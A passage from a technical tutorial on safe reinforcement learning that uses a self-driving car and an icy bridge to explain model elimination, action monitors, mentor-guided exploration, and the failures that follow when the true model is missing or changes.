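The agent can therefore rank the permitted policies using any surviving model, and the top-ranked policy will be the best of them under the true model. For the car, taking the detour at once has a value of −10 and waiting an hour at the turn-off first has a value of −70 under both models, so the car can identify its best permitted policy without knowing which model is true.

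The result also holds approximately. Sunehag and Hutter prove that if two models differ by at most d in the probability of any future event under a policy, the policy's values in the two models differ by at most d/(1 − γ), for rewards between 0 and 1. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the difference is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. If this holds for every permitted policy, an agent that plans with the wrong surviving model loses at most 0.2 in value, because the model may overvalue the policy the agent picks by up to 0.1 and undervalue the best permitted policy by up to 0.1.

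Lattimore and colleagues build this idea into their algorithm. When the surviving models' values differ by no more than ε/4 for every policy it compares, the algorithm stops experimenting and follows the policy that is best under the first model on its list. If engineers let it compare only permitted policies, each of those policies has the same value under both bridge models, so the algorithm takes the detour instead of testing the bridge.

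### Safety without identification

The car also stays safe as long as it keeps obeying the action monitors of both surviving models. The safety theorem requires only that one of these models be the true one.

Since no more models will be eliminated, the set of actions the car is permitted to take in any given situation will never grow.

### The cost of permanent caution

The best permitted policy can be far worse than the best policy. If the bridge is firm, each trip takes 10 minutes by the side road instead of 2 over the bridge. With two trips a day, the car wastes about 97 hours a year, and further driving doesn't reduce the loss. The theory sets no limit on this gap. If the side road took ten hours, the car would still have to use it, and if there were no side road, the car would have to stop at the turn-off permanently.

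The surviving models do at least bound how much the agent can lose through ignorance. Caution loses it 8 minutes a trip if the bridge is firm and nothing if it is icy, so information about the bridge can never save more than 8 minutes a trip.

Yang and colleagues describe another way an agent can lose good options. The safe states may form several separate regions, like road networks on either side of a river. An agent that explores outwards from one region will probably never reach the others unless it starts again there.

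### Acting on one survivor

An agent can safely plan with a single surviving model only as long as it chooses among the permitted policies. If it also drops the other models' monitors, it can kill its passengers. For example, crossing is the best policy under the model with a firm bridge, so an agent that trusted this model would cross at once, even if the real bridge were weak.

A long record of safe driving doesn't make that choice any safer. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it, and for indistinguishable models this ratio is always 1. If the engineers initially gave the bridge a 1 percent chance of being icy, the software's estimate should still be 1 percent after ten years of uneventful detours.

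### New tasks and new safety rules

The equal-value result holds for any reward that the agent can calculate from its actions and observations. If the owner sets the car to save fuel instead of time, each permitted route will still have the same value under both bridge models.

What convergence guarantees depends on how the agent reached its final list of models. Lattimore and colleagues' return test may keep two models that disagree about the colour of passing cars, because colour does not yet affect reward. If the owner then starts paying for every red car the software counts, the two models will predict different rewards for the same route. An agent that has only followed one policy has a similar problem. A driver who always parks at the station has no evidence about parking at the market, and will need it if the station car park closes.

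Some tasks require a forbidden action. If the owner wants a parcel delivered to a house reachable only by the bridge, both models correctly predict that no permitted policy will deliver it, but they disagree about whether the delivery is possible at all.

These predictions remain reliable if the safety rule becomes stricter, but not if it becomes looser. Suppose the owner removes the passengers and lifts the ban on entering the bridge. The car has no evidence about what will happen if it crosses.

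### Harm that leaves no trace

The proof of equal values relies on rewards depending only on what the agent observes. Suppose an old water main runs under the side road. In the first model the main is sound, and in the second every passing car weakens it. The car has no sensor to detect the difference, so the two models are indistinguishable. If the owner counts the damage as equivalent to 30 minutes a trip, the detour is worth −10 under the first model and −40 under the second.

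Whether the elimination loop prevents such damage depends on the safety condition the engineers wrote for the second model. If the condition forbids weakening the pipe, the model's action monitor blocks the side road, and the car has to stop at the turn-off. If the condition mentions only the bridge, the monitor lets the car take the side road on every trip, and no observation will reveal the omission.

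### Convergence without a date

Fulton and Platzer's convergence theorem doesn't bound the number of rounds needed to remove the last wrong model, because it doesn't specify the chance of removing one in each round. If that chance is 0.001, removing three wrong models can take up to 3,000 rounds on average.

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent eventually acts optimally, but it can't tell when it has started to do so. Suppose one candidate matches the true model except that it predicts the brakes will fail on their 10,000th use. The agent can't distinguish the two from the first 9,999 uses. For random environments, the guarantee is weaker because it is only probabilistic. The agent removes a model once the probability that model assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest such probability. With N models, the agent's value eventually comes within any chosen distance of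 the optimal value with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For six models and z = 0.01, this lower bound is 95 percent, but the theorem again gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

A bound on the number of mistakes doesn't determine when elimination will finish either. The optimistic agent in the deterministic example makes at most 138 mistakes, but the last one could come next week or in twenty years. To know that elimination has finished, the agent has to search the remaining models for a safe test and find none.

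### Optimal after the crash

Both optimality results compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so the optimistic car counts as optimal once it has wrecked itself on an icy bridge.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) states this consequence and proves a worse one. It considers agents whose value approaches the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate, and assumes that the true environment never offers endless, almost perfect rewards. With probability 1, such an agent will either cause any given event or eventually lose every recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

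The agent can never rule out that some neglected action has become the best one, so it has to keep trying every action. With a finite list of models, it eventually runs out of models to test and can stop, but on an icy bridge the first test is fatal.

Measuring performance over separate episodes can hide an irreversible loss in the same way. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some definitions of *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, treat the outcome of earlier episodes as given. If an agent falls into a trap in the first episode, these definitions count regret from the fall in that episode only.

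Plaut and colleagues avoid this by comparing two runs from the same starting point, one with the agent and one with a mentor. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses one unit of reward at every step after the first, so its regret is 99 after 100 steps and keeps growing.

### Outside data, limited trials and accepted risk

To get beyond the detour, the car needs something that the original setup didn't provide, such as outside data. Suppose the council installs a sensor that always reports "firm" when the bridge is firm, but also reports "firm" on one in 1,000 occasions when it is icy. If the chance of ice was 1 percent, a report of "firm" reduces it to about one in 100,000. This calculation requires a new assumption about the sensor's error rate, which the car has no safe way to check. If the engineers assume that the sensor is never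 wrong, the elimination loop can remove the icy model outright, and the car's safety then depends on that sensor.

A limited trial replaces the dangerous action with one whose worst result is bearable. The car could push an unmanned trolley onto the bridge and see whether it skids. The trolley is lost if the bridge is icy, and the test works only if trolleys skid exactly when cars do. Plaut and colleagues observe that people learn a lot from bad experiences that stop short of disaster, such as when food poisoning makes someone more careful about food. Their theory doesn't yet cover this kind of learning.

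The owner could also accept some probability of a crash. One crossing settles permanently whether there is ice, so the owner takes the risk once and saves time on every later trip. With a 1 percent chance of ice and 1,000 trips to come, the expected saving is 0.99 × 8 × 1,000 = 7,920 minutes. The crossing is worth it only if the owner would rather crash than lose 792,000 minutes, or 550 days, of travelling time, and few passengers would.

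The calculation also relies entirely on the initial estimate of 1 percent, which safe driving cannot correct. If 10,000 owners made the same choice at separate bridges, about 100 would crash, but if they all used the same bridge, one car could test it for the rest.

### An adviser who avoids traps

The remaining option is to ask someone who knows. In Kosoy's model, the agent can either act itself or delegate the decision to an adviser, whose action it then observes. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it, and one hypothesis must be correct about both.

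Kosoy calls an adviser *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

The first condition says that if a hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking an action, that action is safe under the hypothesis. The agent uses this to test its own actions. It samples a hypothesis, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and checks each intended action against every surviving hypothesis. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the adviser. Fulton and Platzer's action monitors do the same job, but they rely on a proof instead of the adviser's behaviour.

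Suppose the adviser is a nervous local driver who knows whether the bridge is icy or firm. The driver always takes the detour if it is icy and crosses on one trip in ten if it is firm. The two models start out equally likely. When the software samples the firm model, the best action under that model is to cross, but the driver would never cross under the icy model, so the software lets the driver decide. Once the driver crosses, the icy model is ruled out and the car crosses on every later trip. Each of those trips takes 2 minutes, while the driver would still average 9.2.

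If the driver takes the detour, the firm model loses a little probability, since it assigned that choice a probability of only 0.9. Kosoy's algorithm discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. With η = 0.01, it discards the firm model after 44 detours in a row. The car then stops asking and treats the bridge as icy. A driver who knows that the bridge is firm would produce such a run about 1 percent of the time. In general, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1) for N hypotheses.

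The error only wastes time in this example, but it could be fatal in others, because the agent no longer checks its actions against the discarded hypothesis. Kosoy accepts this as a calculated risk.

The main theorem limits the agent's regret, measured from the start and averaged over time, to at most a constant times

[ N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and τ reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be. If 1 − γ shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead. The limit on its average loss then falls to a tenth, and the number of times it may need to delegate grows only tenfold. A longer list is expensive. Doubling N multiplies the limit by nearly three. The designers also have to fix the discount factor in advance, because η and the length of each sampling period depend on it.

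### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a countably infinite set of models and let each prediction depend on the whole history. The true environment must be among the models, and the mentor's policy must be in a countable set of candidate policies. Actual rewards must also stay above some small positive number.

At each step, the agent adds models to a group, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then plans for the worst model in the group. Suppose the model with a firm bridge has probability 0.99 and the model with an icy bridge has probability 0.01. With β = 0.95, the group contains only the firm model and the agent would cross, but raising β to 0.995 adds the icy model and the agent takes the detour. Since safe driving never changes these probabilities, β determines whether the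 agent crosses until the mentor provides new evidence.

The agent decides whether to ask the mentor by drawing one model of the environment and one of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculating how well that mentor would do in that environment. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

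Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two options by coin flip and one yields twice the reward, the agent comes to favour that one.

Their safety theorem makes deliberate use of indistinguishable models. Take any event that has never happened, such as the car entering the bridge. Alongside the true model μ, the list contains a copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The icy model is a copy of this kind. Until someone crosses, no observation can separate the two, so the copy keeps a constant share c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the worst-case group, and the agent won't be the first to cause the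 event. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole life is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model. With c = 0.1 and w = 0.01, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. If the mentor first demonstrates for long enough to raise w to 0.5, then β = 0.9995 is enough.

Nobody has to describe the disaster in advance, but the list of candidate models must contain the copy. It does if a computer can recognise the event from the history within certain limits of time and memory. The agent is equally reluctant to cause harmless events for the first time, so it won't cross a firm bridge until the mentor has done so. After the mentor crosses, the agent eliminates the copy because its prediction was wrong.

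The results are far from a usable controller. The calculation is intractable except for very simple lists, and the theorems give no rate at which value improves or questions become less frequent. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's present situation, so Plaut and colleagues class it with the guarantees that excuse earlier errors. The safety theorem, however, separately shows that unprecedented errors are unlikely.

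Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, which hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more. It too eventually matches the mentor's performance and stops handing over control. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both a weak mentor and agents designed to be asymptotically optimal.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

A car is rarely in exactly the same situation twice, so a mentor's answer is useful only if it also applies to similar ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm that asks less and less often, for cases where the agent could learn the mentor's type of policy if mistakes were harmless.

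Plaut and colleagues' later work on irreversible dynamics extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. If the mentor has already demonstrated that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. The method relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that if the mentor would take an action in one state, taking it in a nearby state has nearly the same effects as the mentor's own choice there.

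The agent never sees its rewards, so its guarantee against harm has to hold for every definition of harm that satisfies this assumption. One such definition is drifting away from the states the mentor would have reached. If total expected harm over T steps is at most R, the agent's expected reward is at most (T + 1)R below that of a mentor who started in the same place. R shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

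Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, both the total loss and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce these numbers, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

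The three approaches suit different problems.

| | Environments | Assumption about the adviser | Agent compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finite list, finitely many states | Always safe, and optimal with probability above ε | Best policy, from the start |
| Cohen and Hutter | Infinite list, any dependence on history | Policy is on the agent's list | Mentor, from the agent's present situation |
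| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many fully visible states | Policy is learnable and carries over to similar states | Mentor, from the start |

If two bridges look the same to the car's sensors, the car treats them as the same state, even if one is firm and the other icy. A driver who crosses the firm bridge would therefore teach the car to cross the icy one. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that the agent sees the full state and can measure distances between states perfectly. They acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

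An adviser's ignorance is just as dangerous. If the local driver doesn't know about the ice and crosses when asked, the car crashes the first time it asks for help. Kosoy assumes this can't happen. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only events that the agent causes, so it doesn't rule out a crash while the mentor is driving.

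## When the true model is missing or changes

Nearly every guarantee so far depends on realizability, the assumption that the true model is on the list. Real brakes rarely have a strength of exactly 2, 4 or 8, and their strength changes with heat, wear and load. The table shows what each guarantee loses if the assumption is false.

| Guarantee | What the true model contributes | What can happen without it |
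|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions are safe | Its action monitor blocks every dangerous action | An action passes every monitor and causes a crash |
| Elimination ends with the true model or models indistinguishable from it | No observation contradicts it | The list empties, or a false model stays on it |
| Statistical elimination keeps the true model with high probability | It is there to keep | The bound places no limit on how wrong the remaining model is |
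| An optimistic agent eventually does as well as possible | Some surviving model always predicts at least the best available reward | All the models underrate the best policy, so the agent never tries it |
| Indistinguishable survivors give the correct value of each permitted policy | Its values are the real ones | The models agree with one another and are all wrong |

### When every candidate fails

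When no candidate model is correct, the best outcome is for observations to rule them all out early. For example, if the brakes have a strength of 3, the first one-second test eliminates all six candidates. Having no candidates left means that the list was incomplete, the environment has changed, or a sensor is faulty.

Fulton and Platzer's program permits each action that is safe under every model that has not been eliminated. A statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so once the last model is gone, the program permits every action, including driving onto the bridge at full speed. Their theorem is still correct because it assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate, so the set never empties. But a real car may have no accurate model, and a controller running this program would then drop all its restrictions as soon as observations had ruled out every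 model.

An implementation needs to check explicitly whether any candidate models remain after elimination, before it chooses an action. If none remain, the software should leave the loop and run a fallback, such as full braking.

The fallback, full braking, must be justified separately. Suppose the car starts its first braking test 110 metres from the turn-off, which is far enough for the weakest brakes on the list. If the real strength is 3, the alarm comes with about 91 metres left, and the car needs 48 to stop. If it is 1.5, the alarm comes at about the same distance, but the car needs 114 metres to stop and enters the bridge at about 8 metres per second. Full braking works here if the brakes are at least as strong as the weakest candidate. This assumption is much weaker than realizability, and a workshop can check it.

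In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer suggest two ways to relax the assumption that an accurate model is on the list. Before the system runs, engineers can apply their library of model updates repeatedly. They then need to assume only that some sequence of updates turns a starting model into an accurate one. If every model on the list is still eliminated, the software can look for any model that predicts reasonable behaviour, even one without a safety proof. Fulton and Platzer recommend this only as a last resort.

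### A wrong model that fits so far

It is more dangerous if a false model survives. Suppose the brakes have a strength of 4 when cool, but after three seconds of continuous braking they overheat and their strength falls to 2. Every candidate assumes a constant strength. The software has run a hundred one-second tests, letting the brakes cool between tests, and each result exactly matched the models with a strength of 4. The car now makes its first full stop from 20 metres per second and starts braking 50 metres before the turn-off.

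| Seconds of braking | Predicted speed | Actual speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m |
| 1 | 16 m/s | 16 m/s | 32 m |
| 2 | 12 m/s | 12 m/s | 18 m |
| 3 | 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m |
| 4 | 4 m/s | 6 m/s | 1 m |

The transition monitors reject both surviving models after four seconds, when the car is 1 metre from the turn-off. The car enters the bridge at nearly 6 metres per second.

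More one-second tests would not have helped, because fading brakes and constant brakes give the same result in all of them. Including a candidate with fading brakes would have helped, because it would have passed the same tests and its action monitor would have made the car start braking 58 metres before the turn-off instead of 50. Alternatively, the engineers could have had the car make one long stop, with plenty of road to spare, before relying on the shorter distance.

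### The closest model wins

When outcomes are random, the list of candidates may never become empty. Dyagilev and colleagues' algorithm removes a candidate if it assigned probability 0 to an observation or if it trails the leading candidate by too much. The second rule can't remove the leader, so if every candidate assigns every outcome a positive probability, at least one always survives, however badly it predicts.

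In the tyre example, new tyres slip in 10 percent of braking tests and worn tyres in 30 percent. Suppose the real tyres are half worn and slip in 15 percent. Each test then adds an average of 0.049 nats of evidence for the new-tyre model over the worn-tyre model, and the algorithm typically removes the worn-tyre model after about a hundred tests. The car may now exceed 25 metres per second, even though neither model describes its tyres.

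The software settles on the model with the smallest D, the average evidence against a model per step. A true model has a D of zero. Here D is 0.012 for new tyres and 0.061 for worn ones, so the software settles on new tyres. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, when the learner doesn't influence the data, the probability of every model that doesn't have the smallest D falls towards zero as the data accumulate (surveyed in Esponda and Pouzo, 2026, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*).

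Two models can also be equally close to the true one. In one of the survey's examples, a coin is fair but the learner considers only a 25 or a 75 percent chance of heads. The learner's belief swings forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. Permanent elimination would hide this problem, because with two candidates and δ = 0.05, Dyagilev and colleagues' rule removes one of them after 16 flips on average, and chance determines which one.

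### The agent's own data decide which model is closest

An agent's actions influence what it observes, so its policy helps determine which model is closest. Suppose one second of braking takes 4 metres per second off the car's speed in town but only 2 on the motorway. The candidates are constant strengths of 2, 4 and 8, and the speedometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. On average, each test in town gives 2 nats of evidence for 4 over 2, and each test on the motorway gives 2 nats for 2 over 4. If nine tests in ten take place in town, the evidence for 4 over 2 grows by an average of 1.6 nats per test, and the software removes the strength-2 candidate after three or four tests.

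The remaining model predicts that the car can stop from 30 metres per second in 113 metres, but the car needs 225. The likelihood score averages over all the places where the car has driven, while the car's safety depends on the worst of them.

Borkar and Varaiya's theorem on certainty equivalence covers lists that contain the true model, and Borkar and Varaiya discuss the other case only briefly. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, give a general description of where such a learner can end up. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour and a belief that support each other:

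- The behaviour is the best available if the belief is right.
- The belief gives weight only to the models that are closest to the truth on the data this behaviour produces.

Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to environments with changing states. They weight the evidence from each state and action by how often it occurs in the long run. If the agent cares little enough about future rewards, its policy and these frequencies can only converge to an equilibrium. For a more patient agent, the proof also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more.

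When the true model is missing, behaviour may never settle. The 2026 survey gives the example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines too flat to pass through both points.

If the seller keeps charging 2, the line that fits the sales predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller keeps charging 10, every line that fits predicts a revenue of more than 53 at the low price, compared with 20 at the high price, so the seller lowers it again. The price never settles, but the frequency of each price converges, with the seller charging 10 in one period out of 36 in the long run. At those frequencies, the best-fitting line predicts the same revenue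 at both prices.

Later work has found conditions under which behaviour or beliefs do converge. Esponda and Pouzo report that Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved one such result in 2021 for settings with finitely many actions and outcomes. They showed that an action is stable exactly when it is the only best action under every belief limited to the models closest to the truth on the data that action produces. An action is stable if an agent whose initial belief is close enough to those models will very probably settle on it.

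Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2023 that a tiny error in the models can produce a completely wrong belief. In a version of their example with numbers added, an agent wants to know whether its ability is 0.2 or 0.4. Its chance of success is its effort times its ability, plus a baseline. The true ability is 0.2 and the true baseline is 0.31, but the agent assumes a baseline of 0.30. The agent makes less effort as it becomes more certain, because it has less to learn. At an effort of 0.05, it succeeds 32 percent of the time. Given its assumed baseline, it would expect 31 percent if its ability were 0.2 and 32 percent if its ability were 0.4. An agent that is nearly sure of the right answer therefore collects evidence against it, and ends up believing its ability is 0.4 whichever ability is true.

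These results describe the long-run outcome of learning and don't rule out a crash before then. They also leave out the most useful warning that the true model is missing, which is an empty list of candidates, because Esponda and Pouzo assume that at least one candidate can account for every observation that could occur.

### Returning to states the model covers

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer proposed how an agent should act when its model is violated, and their elimination method builds on this proposal. The agent has one proven model. While the transition monitor accepts what happens, the agent may take only actions that pass the action monitor. After the transition monitor rejects a transition, the agent may take any action, on the grounds that the model no longer gives a reason to prefer the proven actions.

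A refined version gives the agent a different reward while the model is failing. It replaces the monitor's yes-or-no output with a number measuring how far the observed state is from the predicted one, and the agent learns to keep this error small. This is meant to bring the agent back to states that the model describes correctly, where the proven restrictions apply again.

One test of the method used a simulated cruise control in which the gap to the car in front could suddenly shrink by 2 units, with a probability of 5 percent. The learned policies were run from about 12,850 starting states. The basic version of the method crashed from between 3 and 7 of these states, depending on the length of training, while an ordinary learning algorithm crashed from more than 10,500. The ordinary algorithm crashed almost as often without any disturbance, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage.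 The safer policy was also of little use as a cruise control, because from at least 96 percent of the starting states it fell so far behind that it lost the other car.

The refined version slightly reduced the number of crashing states, from 3 to 2 with disturbances at 5 percent, from 18 to 16 at 25 percent and from 41 to 34 at 50 percent.

The safety theorem covers only environments that the model describes accurately, so it doesn't apply once the fallback starts. A small prediction error doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the turn-off at 15 metres per second, and its hot brakes have a strength of 2 instead of the 4 in the model. It needs 56 metres to stop. Braking for a second produces an error of 2 metres per second, while holding its speed produces none, because the model is accurate when the car isn't braking. An agent that minimized only the prediction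 error would hold its speed, and a second later it would have 45 metres left, which is too short a distance to stop in.

Fulton and Platzer note that safety guarantees do not carry over to an inaccurate model unless its deviations are bounded. If engineers know that the deceleration is at most d below the model's value B, the car can allow a stopping distance of v²/(2(B − d)) at speed v. With B = 4 and d = 2, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would allow 100 metres, which is enough for the overheated brakes. However, the car must then always brake as if they were hot.

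### Environments that change

Even a complete list can fail if the environment changes. Suppose a test shows a strength of 4, the software removes the candidates with a strength of 2, and the owner then loads the car so heavily that the strength drops to 2. The model that is now correct was on the original list, but the software has discarded it. The next reading will eliminate the remaining candidates, perhaps too late for the car to stop.

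Statistical scores that never discard old tests react slowly to change. After 1,000 tests on new tyres, the new-tyre model leads by about 116 nats. If the tyres then wear out, the lead shrinks by 0.154 nats per test, so the worn-tyre model catches up after about 750 more tests. Scoring only recent tests makes the software react faster but gives it less evidence.

If engineers know when a change can happen, the software can restore the full list of candidate models at that point. Fulton and Platzer do this in their second simulation, between the intersection and the crosswalk. What the car learned at the intersection is not evidence about the pedestrian. Fulton and Platzer present the simulation as a demonstration and give no separate crash or reward figures for it.

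To restore models safely, they require each task to end only in states where the next one can safely start. Suppose the crosswalk begins 20 metres after the intersection, and the restored list includes brakes with a strength of 2. The car must then leave the intersection at no more than about 8.9 metres per second, because at 10 those brakes would need 25 metres to stop it. This limit applies even if tests at the intersection had shown that the car's brakes were stronger, since the restored list includes the weaker ones again. The car has to slow down before the software restores the list, because afterwards it may not have enough room to stop.

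The true model must also stay the same within each task. If the brakes can change at any time and by any amount, the software can never safely eliminate a candidate, and the car must always allow 100 metres to stop. A limit on the speed of change helps. For example, if braking strength can fall by at most 0.1 per day, then after a test measures a strength of 4, the car must allow 50 metres on the same day, 67 metres ten days later and 100 metres after twenty days. The software can restart this calculation from each new test result.

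### Warning signs

Software can watch for most of these problems while the system runs:

- The surviving set is empty. The software should switch to the fallback before it computes any permitted actions.
- Models remain, but no action is safe under all of them. The car may have entered a trap, or the software may have restored models in an unsafe state.
- Prediction errors keep falling on the same side, even though each is within the tolerance. If errors in either direction are equally likely, ten in a row on one side happen by chance only once in 512 sets of ten.
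- The leading model fits worse than it should by its own account. If it predicts about 40 slips in 400 tests, give or take 6, and the sensors record 60, the model is probably wrong even if every other candidate is worse.
- The lead keeps passing from one model to another after a large number of tests.
- An eliminated model predicts recent transitions better than the survivors do. To notice this, the software has to keep running the monitors of eliminated models in the background.
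- The car is about to do something outside its tested range, such as braking for longer, from a higher speed or with a heavier load than in any test so far.
- The evidence that ruled out a dangerous model is old, or dates from before a repair, a change of load or a change in the weather.
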